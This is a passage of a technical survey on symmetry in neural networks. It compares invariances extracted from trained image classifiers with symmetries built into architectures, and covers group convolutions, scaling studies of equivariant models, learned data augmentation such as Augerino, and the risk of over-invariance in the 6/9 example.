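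People needed larger changes in the early-layer statistics than in the middle or late ones, whether Kamao and colleagues measured the changes by pixel contrast or by any of three measures of image similarity. They conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing does.

Feather and colleagues found that early-layer metamers were the easiest to recognise. This appears to conflict with the previous finding, but both would follow if the early layer keeps almost all the detail in an image. Its metamers would then look like the photograph, and its responses would also change with small differences that people miss.

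Kamao and colleagues showed images for a fifth of a second, away from the centre of gaze, where people see less fine detail. For the early and middle layers, people also needed larger changes to notice a difference when the image was farther from the centre. Some of the insensitivity may therefore be specific to peripheral vision. Extracting a network's invariances also cannot reveal changes that people ignore but that alter the network's output.

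## Symmetries built into a network by hand

If a change that people ignore alters a network's output, the network has no invariance to that change to extract, but a designer can build one in. The designer chooses a transformation before training, such as a shift or a rotation, and ties the network's weights together so that the symmetry holds whatever values the weights take during training. The oldest example is the convolutional layer.

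### Why convolution gives only approximate shift invariance

A convolutional layer's activations shift along with the image, so summing them over the whole grid gives a number that does not depend on where the object is. Fukushima made this argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested modern networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving or resizing each by a single pixel, a change people cannot see. The predicted label changed in up to 30% of cases, depending on the network and on how the photograph was placed in the frame.

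Much of the problem comes from *stride*. To save computation, many layers keep activations only at every second position, and pooling over separate 2 × 2 blocks has a similar effect. Suppose a filter gives 1 when a spot is exactly under its centre and 0 otherwise, and the layer keeps only even positions. The kept activations then sum to 1 for a spot at position 4 but 0 for a spot at position 5. In InceptionResNetV2, the strides multiply to 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

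Blurring the activations before skipping positions helps make a network invariant to shifts, but a later ReLU can undo the benefit. Azulay and Weiss give the example of the row (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a copy shifted one place to the left. Blurring both with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. If the network then subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the totals become 0 and 1. (The paper prints 6 instead of 1, but the conclusion is the same.) In their tests, networks with added blurring still changed their label after about 15% of one-pixel shifts when the photograph had an unfamiliar size.

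Training on randomly shifted images did not solve the problem either. ImageNet photographs tend to show the object large and in the middle, and the networks learned to ignore shifts mainly in photographs of that kind. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of test images that closely resembled the training set, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. A small network with no stride, trained on CIFAR-10, was exactly invariant to shifts even at image sizes it had not been trained on, and was about as accurate as the same network with stride. However, removing stride takes too much computation for large photographs.

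### One filter in four rotations

Cohen and Welling extended convolution from shifts to other groups. Their *group convolution* of an image x with a filter w is

(x ⋆ w)(g) = Σₚ Σₖ xₖ(p) wₖ(g⁻¹p),

where p runs over the pixels, k over the channels, and g over the transformations in the group. For each g, the layer transforms the filter by g and adds up the products of weights and pixels. (The term g⁻¹p finds the weight that lies over pixel p after the filter has moved.) If the group contains only shifts, this is ordinary convolution.

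For a small example, take the earlier patch with 5 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 9 in the bottom row, and the filter with 1 and −1 in the top row and zeros below. Turning the filter clockwise in quarter turns gives four responses:

- no turn: 5 − 3 = 2
- a quarter turn: 3 − 9 = −6
- a half turn: 9 − 2 = 7
- three quarter turns: 2 − 5 = −3

Turning the patch a quarter turn anticlockwise makes its rows (3, 9) and (5, 2). The same four filters now give −6, 7, −3 and 2, which are the previous numbers moved up one place, with the first now at the end. The list is therefore equivariant to quarter turns, and its maximum, 7, is invariant to them. This holds for any weights, so training cannot break it. The construction does not guarantee either property for a turn of 45 degrees.

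Later layers receive activations with both a position and a rotation, so their filters need a weight for each combination. This lets them detect parts in a particular relative orientation, such as two strokes at a right angle, however the digit is rotated. Taking the maximum over rotations after every layer discards the relative orientation. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, Cohen and Welling's ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. Taking the maximum after every layer lowered it to 3.21%, and taking it only once, after the last convolution, lowered it to 2.28%.

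All these networks had about the same number of weights, but they needed different amounts of computation. Cohen and Welling replaced the 20 filters in each layer with 10 filters, each applied in four rotations, which produce 40 grids of activations. A layer that connects 40 grids to 40 others needs about four times as many multiplications as one that connects 20 to 20.

*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) cites a theorem that a linear operation is equivariant to a group if and only if it is a group convolution, so equivariant linear layers must use this construction. Large groups are difficult to handle this way because the number of filter copies grows with the size of the group. Cohen and Welling mention an earlier design by Gens and Domingos, deep symmetry networks (2014), which handles groups with many parameters by storing only a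 sparse set of activations and accepting approximate equivariance.

*Steerable* networks calculate the responses at the angles in between. If brightness rises at rate a to the right and b upwards, it rises at rate a cos θ + b sin θ in the direction θ. Two filters therefore give the response at every angle, and the largest response, √(a² + b²), stays the same when the image turns. This is only approximately true on a pixel grid, because turning an image by an angle that is not a multiple of 90° requires estimating values between pixels.

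### Comparison with extraction

| | Built in by hand | Extracted from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the transformation | The designer, before training | Training, within the forms the researcher allows |
| Exact or approximate | Exact for the chosen group, apart from borders, stride and the pixel grid | Usually approximate |
| Away from the training data | Still holds | May fail |
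| Which transformations | Those with a known formula, mostly shifts, turns, flips and rescalings | Also changes that depend on the image and have no name |
| Cost | Design work, and often more computation per weight | A search or extra training for each network or unit |
| What one can check | The symmetry itself, by proof | The output on sampled images, and whether people agree |

*Hand-specified symmetries compared with extracted invariances.*

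In the Stretch-and-Squeeze experiments, units tolerated some large changes better than rotations, shifts and rescalings, and a designer could not have built in tolerance to those large changes without first knowing what they were. This is the strongest argument for extraction (fourth row of the table). The strongest argument for building symmetries in is that extraction describes a network's behaviour only near the images used (third row).

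Exact invariance can also be harmful, because a network that is exactly invariant to half turns must give the same scores to a 6 and to a 9 of the same shape. A network without this built-in symmetry can learn to ignore small rotations and still respond to large ones. Some methods combine built-in and learned invariance. In Augerino, for example, the designer chooses the transformations and training determines the range of each.

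### Could trained layers be group convolutions already?

Mallat argued in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) that ordinary trained layers may act as convolutions over groups larger than the group of shifts. If so, the unnamed invariances to be extracted would have the same mathematical structure as the built-in ones.

Mallat starts from *local symmetries*, which are invertible transformations that preserve an image's class if they are small enough. The size limit may depend on the image, since a deformation that preserves the class of one digit can turn another into a different digit. Averaging over these transformations helps a classifier, but they can trace complicated curves through activation space, and a layer's linear step cannot average along a curve.

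In Mallat's solution, one layer turns the complicated transformation into a simple rearrangement of its own outputs, and the next averages or filters along that rearrangement. The four rotated filters are an example of the first layer, because turning the patch moves every pixel but only moves the four responses along by one place. In Mallat's example from sound, raising a note's pitch multiplies all its frequencies without shortening it, which is a complicated change to the sound wave. A layer of filters tuned to evenly spaced pitches turns this change into approximately a shift from one filter to the next.

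The formal result has a strong condition. Let Gⱼ be the group of local symmetries that rearranges the outputs of layer j. Mallat requires that

Gⱼ = Gⱼ₋₁ ⋊ Hⱼ,

which means that each layer keeps the previous layer's group and adds a new set of transformations, Hⱼ. (The symbol ⋊ stands for a way of combining two groups in which members of one may alter members of the other, as a rotation changes the direction of a shift.) Starting from shifts, the first layer might add rotations, and a much later one might add changes between styles of chair. Given this condition, Mallat proves that each layer is a convolution over the group of the layer before it.

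Mallat notes that general deep networks need not satisfy the condition, except for shifts at the start of the network. Training adjusts filters directly and never computes a group, so Mallat calls the groups a "mathematical ghost" behind the filters. The theorem describes what trained layers would look like if their symmetries were organised in this way, but does not establish whether they are. The follow-up, *Multiscale Hierarchical Convolutional Networks* (2017), built the structure into new networks, so it did not settle the question for ordinary ones.

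The argument suggests that one could test an extraction method by checking whether the image transformation it recovers mostly rearranges the activations at some layer. The 2017 method of Kilcher and colleagues varies a layer's filters smoothly but does not test for such a rearrangement.

### Rotated copies in an ordinary network

Some early layers provide direct evidence of the kind of structure Mallat describes. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a photograph classifier with no built-in rotation symmetry. They found many units that were transformed copies of one another, including ten that detect curves in different orientations. Rotating an image that activates one of these ten makes the others respond in turn, as in the example with four filters.

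The weights between layers show the same pattern. A later curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation, and this arrangement rotates with the detector. In a group convolution, the weight between two units depends only on their relative position and orientation. InceptionV1's weights roughly follow this rule, although nobody built it into the network.

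Some units then combine the copies into an invariant response. For example, one set of units detects dog heads facing left, another detects dog heads facing right, and a later unit receives input from both and responds to either. Olah and colleagues also found copies that differed in size, in hue and in the length of a dog's snout, and a designer would be unlikely to list that last transformation.

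These families are less regular than Mallat's theorem requires. Some lack a member, others do not form a group, and individual copies may have slightly different connections. Olah and colleagues found them through long manual inspection and chose some of their examples for clarity, so the article does not establish what share of the network has this structure. As a check, they trained a network in which half the units had 16 built-in rotations. It developed similar families of curve and fur detectors, although its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it.

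### Measuring hundreds of networks

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compared learned and built-in equivariance across 410 photograph classifiers. They rotate the image by a tiny angle t, apply the network, rotate the output back if it is a grid, and calculate how fast the result changes with t at t = 0. This rate, the *Lie derivative*, is zero for every image if the network is equivariant. The reported error is the average squared rate divided by the number of outputs. LieGG uses the same kind of derivative but solves for the transformation, whereas Gruver, Finzi and colleagues choose it.

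Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers had lower errors for shifts, rotations and slanting. They found no significant difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers of equal accuracy, even for shifts, the one transformation that convolution is supposed to handle.

The main cause was *aliasing*, in which detail too fine for the grid appears as a coarser pattern that moves by the wrong amount when the image moves. This happens when a stride of two skips the spot at position 5. Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU create fine detail in both kinds of network. Adding blur to a ResNet-50 reduced the error, but larger models, more data or better training methods could reduce it more.

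All the networks were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and the gap widened for medical images, which look very different. The convolutional networks had no advantage on the medical images. Stride and aliasing had already made their shift equivariance inexact, so this result does not contradict the case for built-in symmetry.

Gruver and colleagues also trained a transformer on rotated MNIST after large-scale pretraining on photographs. Its error rate was 1.14%, half the 2.28% of Cohen and Welling's network, while a steerable network reached 0.68%. Pretraining gave the transformer an advantage, but the result still shows that a network can learn a symmetry well enough to compete with several designs that guarantee it.

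### Does building in symmetry pay at scale?

Building symmetries into a network by hand may be wasted effort if large networks learn them from data. Richard Sutton made the broader argument in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that general methods with more computation tend to overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on a physics problem, predicting how solid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in space, and used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for training. With C for the number of operations, the lowest achievable losses followed the curves

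standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was lower by a factor of about two at every compute budget. On the fitted curves, the ratio falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations. That projection is unreliable because it extends eight orders of magnitude beyond the data and the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap.

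The equivariant network also needed less data, but the standard one caught up when Brehmer and colleagues trained it for thousands of epochs on randomly transformed copies. They also warn that counting operations may overstate the equivariant network's advantage. In their experiments, training times for the same number of operations could differ up to tenfold, and standard transformers may be easier to run efficiently.

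In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger advantage. Their networks, trained on up to 34 million examples, predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The loss again fell as a power law in computation, but the exponent depended on the network's design.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent | Loss left after ten times the computation |
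|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

*Exponents from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. The last column follows from them.*

On these figures, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. Training on rotated copies and penalising outputs that do not rotate with the molecule are less demanding substitutes, but neither changed the unconstrained network's exponent.

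Symmetry is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the networks also differ in what they can represent. The last three all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh improved eSEN's exponent by giving it more detailed directional features, which did not make it more symmetric. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers of similar structure, so their smaller effect is probably a better estimate of what symmetry alone contributes.

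Other work gives reasons not to build symmetries in. Brehmer and colleagues note that recent prominent models of protein folding and molecular shape dropped equivariant designs because they offered no benefit. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) instead trains an unconstrained network to make its internal features equivariant. Increasing the training set from 1 million to 4 million examples made the features more nearly equivariant and improved performance by 40–60%, more than the researchers expected from the extra data alone. Training on rotated copies without this extra objective worked badly, and the largest model did worst. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports that some recent work suggests exact symmetry may hinder scaling as data increases. It adds that in industry the main cost is often the time people spend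 developing and debugging special designs.

The choice also depends on the inputs a network will receive after training. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that training on every orientation closed the gap in task performance but never made an ordinary network exactly equivariant. Training data often cover only some orientations, and an ordinary network has no built-in way to extend what it learned to the rest.

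*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) found that a network with the wrong symmetry built in can need more data than one with no built-in symmetry. The data were points in a ring whose labels repeat n times around the circle. One small network averaged its output over the n correct rotations, and another averaged over n rotations of the wrong size. In theory, the correct symmetry should divide the amount of data needed by n, which corresponds to 1 on Adly's scale. The estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious uncertainty range ran from −0.63 to 1.72, so the experiment does not confirm the size of the reduction.

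Adly also found that an ordinary network trained on all the rotated copies, and averaged over them again at test time, matched the equivariant network exactly. This is expected, because the equivariant network does the same averaging.

For photographs, the clearest recent gain is in computation. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) builds left–right flips into three kinds of image classifier, which roughly halves both their weights and their arithmetic. When a flip swaps two pixels, their sum stays the same and their difference changes sign, so an equivariant linear layer cannot mix sums with differences. A layer with n inputs and n outputs therefore splits into two separate parts of size n/2, which together have 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2 weights instead of n².

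*Quick ViTs* (2025) builds symmetry under the eight combinations of flips and quarter turns into vision transformers. A large model invariant to all eight, trained without labels by a standard method, matched the ordinary version on later tasks with 61% of the computation. A hybrid, with equivariant blocks followed by ordinary ones, did slightly better than the ordinary version with a similar reduction in computation. According to the paper, this is probably because ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, and the ordinary blocks can use orientation as a clue to what a photograph shows.

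## Using learned transformations to train other networks

A network can learn to ignore a transformation through training, without any change to its structure. The usual method is *data augmentation*, which trains the network on altered copies of the training images with their original labels. Designers normally choose the alterations by hand. Kilcher and colleagues suggested using transformations extracted from one network to augment the data for another, as well as for transfer learning and a new kind of pooling.

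### The three proposals

The 2017 paper gives no procedures for these uses, but its method could be adapted to them. For augmentation, one would draw a latent code for each training image, search for an altered image that matches the code, and train the second network on that image with the original label. Running a separate search for every image would be slow for a large dataset.

For transfer learning, the second network could reuse the fixed network's layers up to layer ℓ, with new later layers trained for another task, such as reading letters. Using a newly generated set of filters at layer ℓ for each batch would push the later layers towards invariance to the same changes. This needs no search because the filters supply the variation.

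Ordinary pooling combines one filter's responses at neighbouring positions. The new kind would combine the responses of several generated versions of a filter at the same position. For example, with the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the larger response is 2 for both of the pixel pairs (5, 3) and (3, 5), so swapping the pixels does not change it. The 2017 paper tried only averaging, in the test that gave an accuracy of 0.982.

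Ko and colleagues came closest to testing the augmentation idea. They extracted smooth warps from a ResNet-18 and used them to augment the CIFAR-10 photographs for training a ResNet-18. Accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 92.4% without augmentation and 95.1% with either a default set of augmentations or affine changes. The extracted warps were therefore useful but no better than hand-chosen changes, which is unsurprising because the highest-ranked warps were almost entirely affine. The test does not show whether the warps would help with other images, because they were extracted using the same dataset.

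### Learning how far to transform

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, do without the first network. Their method, Augerino, learns how far to transform the images while it trains the classifier. Each random transformation is

g = exp(Σ εᵢθᵢGᵢ),

where G₁ to G₆ are infinitesimal generators for shifts, rotation, stretches and slanting. Each εᵢ is a random number between −1 and 1, and θᵢ sets the range of the corresponding motion. Training adjusts the network's weights w and the ranges θ together to lower

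average over g of ℓ(f_w(gx)) − λ‖θ‖².

Here ℓ is the classification loss, and the second term rewards wide ranges. Without this term, training would do little to widen the ranges, because the network can fit the training images equally well without any transformations. To classify a new image, Augerino averages the network's predictions over several random transformations of it.

Suppose that rotations of up to 45° (0.785 radians) don't affect the loss and that every larger one adds 2 to it. If the range θ is wider than 0.785, a fraction 1 − 0.785/θ of the rotations exceed 45°. The average loss is therefore flat up to 0.785 and rises at about 2.5 per radian just beyond that. With λ = 0.05, the reward for widening the range there is only about 0.08 per radian, so the range stops growing. It would grow past 45° only if λ exceeded about 1.6. Benton and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.1,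 and the choice made little difference.

Augerino found suitable ranges in several controlled tests. On rotated MNIST digits, it learned to use all rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. On pictures of video-game characters, where the label depended on whether the character was upside down, it learned a range of about 45° either way. When the task was to predict the angle of a face, the range shrank almost to zero.

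On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with standard fixed augmentations, and 93.8% with Augerino when it averaged predictions over four altered copies of each image during training. With one copy, Augerino's accuracy was 92.2%, slightly below that of the fixed augmentations, so the averaging may explain more of the gain than the learned ranges do.

In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks from Training Data* (2020), one reviewer objected that Augerino still needs advance knowledge of the invariance, because the chosen family of transformations has to include it. In their published reply, Benton and colleagues said that the user has to specify "merely a group transformation", not the invariance itself. That is a fair answer for someone who suspects that rotation matters but doesn't know how much of it to allow. It doesn't help with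 an invariance that nobody has thought of, or with stroke width, which the six affine motions cannot change.

Another reviewer argued that λ effectively sets the range, so someone still has to tune it. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer replied that most methods need tuning, and recommended acceptance despite the negative scores. The objection is stronger when accuracy declines gradually than when the loss rises sharply, as in the 45° example. The form of the reward can matter too. *AugNet*, from *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022), which also learns nonlinear invariances, found the correct rotation range with its own penalty but not with Augerino's.

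### Sharing invariances with rare classes

Learned transformations could be especially useful for classes with few training images. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks apply an invariance learned from common classes to rare ones. They used Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They made three versions of this dataset, randomly varying the images' rotation in one, background brightness in another and stroke thickness in the third. After training, they transformed test images in the same way and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

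The predictions changed more for smaller classes in all three versions. Showing the rare classes more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The pattern also persisted when every class had the same five original images and the larger classes had more altered copies of them. The networks had evidently not carried over much of the invariance from one class to another.

Zhou and colleagues adapted MUNIT, an image-to-image translation network, and trained it to vary an image without being told its class. They then used it to alter images from classes with few examples while training the classifier. They left out rotation because they knew of no similar model that had learned it. The classifier became more invariant to brightness and stroke thickness, especially for the smallest classes.

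| Images | Training loss | Without the model | With the model | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Standard | 64.5% | 75.2% | – |
| Traffic signs | For unbalanced data | 77.3% | 81.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 74.3% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | For unbalanced data | 76.7% | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 41.0% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | For unbalanced data | 43.2% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

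*Accuracy averaged over classes, from Zhou and colleagues. All the training sets were unbalanced, and rare classes appeared more often late in training.*

The gain was largest for traffic signs, where the model learned to vary lighting, colour and background. On CIFAR-100, the best result came instead from RandAugment, which uses a hand-chosen set of alterations. The model brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, possibly because it was not powerful enough to preserve the differences between so many classes. It could also lower accuracy for common classes, so Zhou and colleagues normally applied it only to rare ones.

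A network trained on unbalanced data may not have learned the invariance for its rare classes, so it would be better to extract the transformation using images from common classes and then apply it to the rare ones.

### Learning the transformations themselves

*LieAugmenter* also learns the infinitesimal generators, instead of learning only a range for each of six given ones. It trains the classifier on original and transformed images with the same labels, and penalises transformations that hardly change the image. In one test on MNIST, the training digits were rotated by up to 90° either way and the test digits by larger angles.

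| Augmentation | Same range of rotations in training and testing | Larger rotations in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 55.2% |
| True rotations | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Augerino+ | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| LieGAN, then training | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| LieAugmenter | 99.1% | 90.8% |

*Accuracy on rotated MNIST, from LieAugmenter. Augerino+ is a version of Augerino that searches all linear transformations.*

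The paper describes LieAugmenter as matching true rotations in the harder test, but its average accuracy was 8 points lower and varied widely over three runs. LieGAN did about as well. It discovers the transformation first and trains the classifier afterwards, which is also the order one would follow to reuse an extracted transformation. LieAugmenter also cannot thicken strokes.

*RECON* (Urbano, Romero et al., 2025) undoes the transformation instead of training a network to ignore it. An autoencoder separates an image into an estimate of its rotation angle and a code that is the same at every rotation. RECON then rotates the image to the average pose of similar images in the data, which is upright for MNIST digits, and passes it to an existing classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, but the researchers still have to choose the group of transformations.

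*Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) found that local features in photographs were more stable under learned transformations than under strict rotations. This suggests that hand-specified symmetries do not fit natural images perfectly, but the paper did not test transformations extracted from a classifier.

### When a 6 becomes a 9

Augmentation keeps the original label, which is correct only if the transformation preserves what the image shows. A classifier with excessive invariance ignores some changes that matter to people. Transformations extracted from it can include those changes, and a network trained with them can learn to ignore them too.

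Suppose a fixed network cannot distinguish 6s from 9s and gives each label a probability of 0.5 for either digit. Rotating a 6 by 180° leaves all ten class probabilities unchanged, so a method that checks only the outputs would accept the rotation as an invariance. Suppose we then train a second network on equal numbers of 6s and 9s, rotating each image by 180° with probability p and keeping its label. For simplicity, assume that a rotated 6 looks exactly like a 9.

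Of the images that look like a 6, a fraction 1 − p are real 6s and the rest are upside-down 9s labelled "9". The second network can at best assign "9" a probability of p for such an image. With p = 0.2, it still predicts "6", but with a probability of only 0.8. With p = 0.5, it can only guess, like the first network. Without the augmentation, it would have learned the difference from the correct labels.

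Handwritten 6s and 9s are usually not exact rotations of each other. They make up about a fifth of MNIST digits, so guessing between them would limit accuracy to about 90%, yet the network trained on true rotations reached 99.1%. It must have used details of the handwriting to distinguish most upside-down 6s from 9s. But the benchmark labels an upside-down 6 as a 6 even if people would read it as a 9, so a high score does not show that the network classifies digits as people would.

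Augerino partly avoids this error because rotating 6s until they look like 9s raises its training loss. However, it uses the same ranges for every image, a limitation that *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out. An 8 is still an 8 after a half turn, so a range that suits 8s is too wide for 6s. In *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024), Allingham, Mlodozeniec and colleagues learn a separate distribution of transformations for each kind of image, based on how it varies in the data. One could use this distribution to limit an extracted rotation, but their method also starts from a chosen set of transformations.

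Training a network only on small rotations may not limit its invariance to small rotations. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that transformers could become invariant to transformations beyond the range used in training. If the same happens with digits, the network might also become invariant to some of the large rotations that turn a 6 into a 9.

### What an outside check would need

The fixed network cannot be used to check its invariances, because extraction selects changes that the network does not respond to. Another network trained on the same data could have the same faulty invariances. People would therefore have to label the transformed images, as in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, with "not a digit" as one of the options.

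The check should cover each class and several sizes of change, since a small rotation of a 6 may be harmless but a half turn makes it a 9. It also needs enough images to reveal rare errors. If 1% of transformed images have changed their meaning, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5%.

For a familiar transformation, people can often name the exceptions in advance. Gabel and colleagues treat rotation as preserving the labels of MNIST digits, but note in a footnote that an upside-down 9 becomes a 6. Nobody can list the exceptions in advance for an unnamed extracted transformation, so the check has to reveal them.

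The second network needs testing too. An invariance score like that of Lin and colleagues can show whether it has learned to ignore the transformation. In their experiments, affine augmentation raised the score from about 0.09 to 0.18 in the deepest part of a network that labels the regions of a photograph. The score cannot show whether the network should ignore the transformation, so one should also compare the errors for each class on untransformed images between networks trained with and without the augmentation. If the augmentation made the network confuse 5% of 6s and 9s, overall accuracy on MNIST would fall by only about one percentage point, and improvements on other digits could hide the loss.
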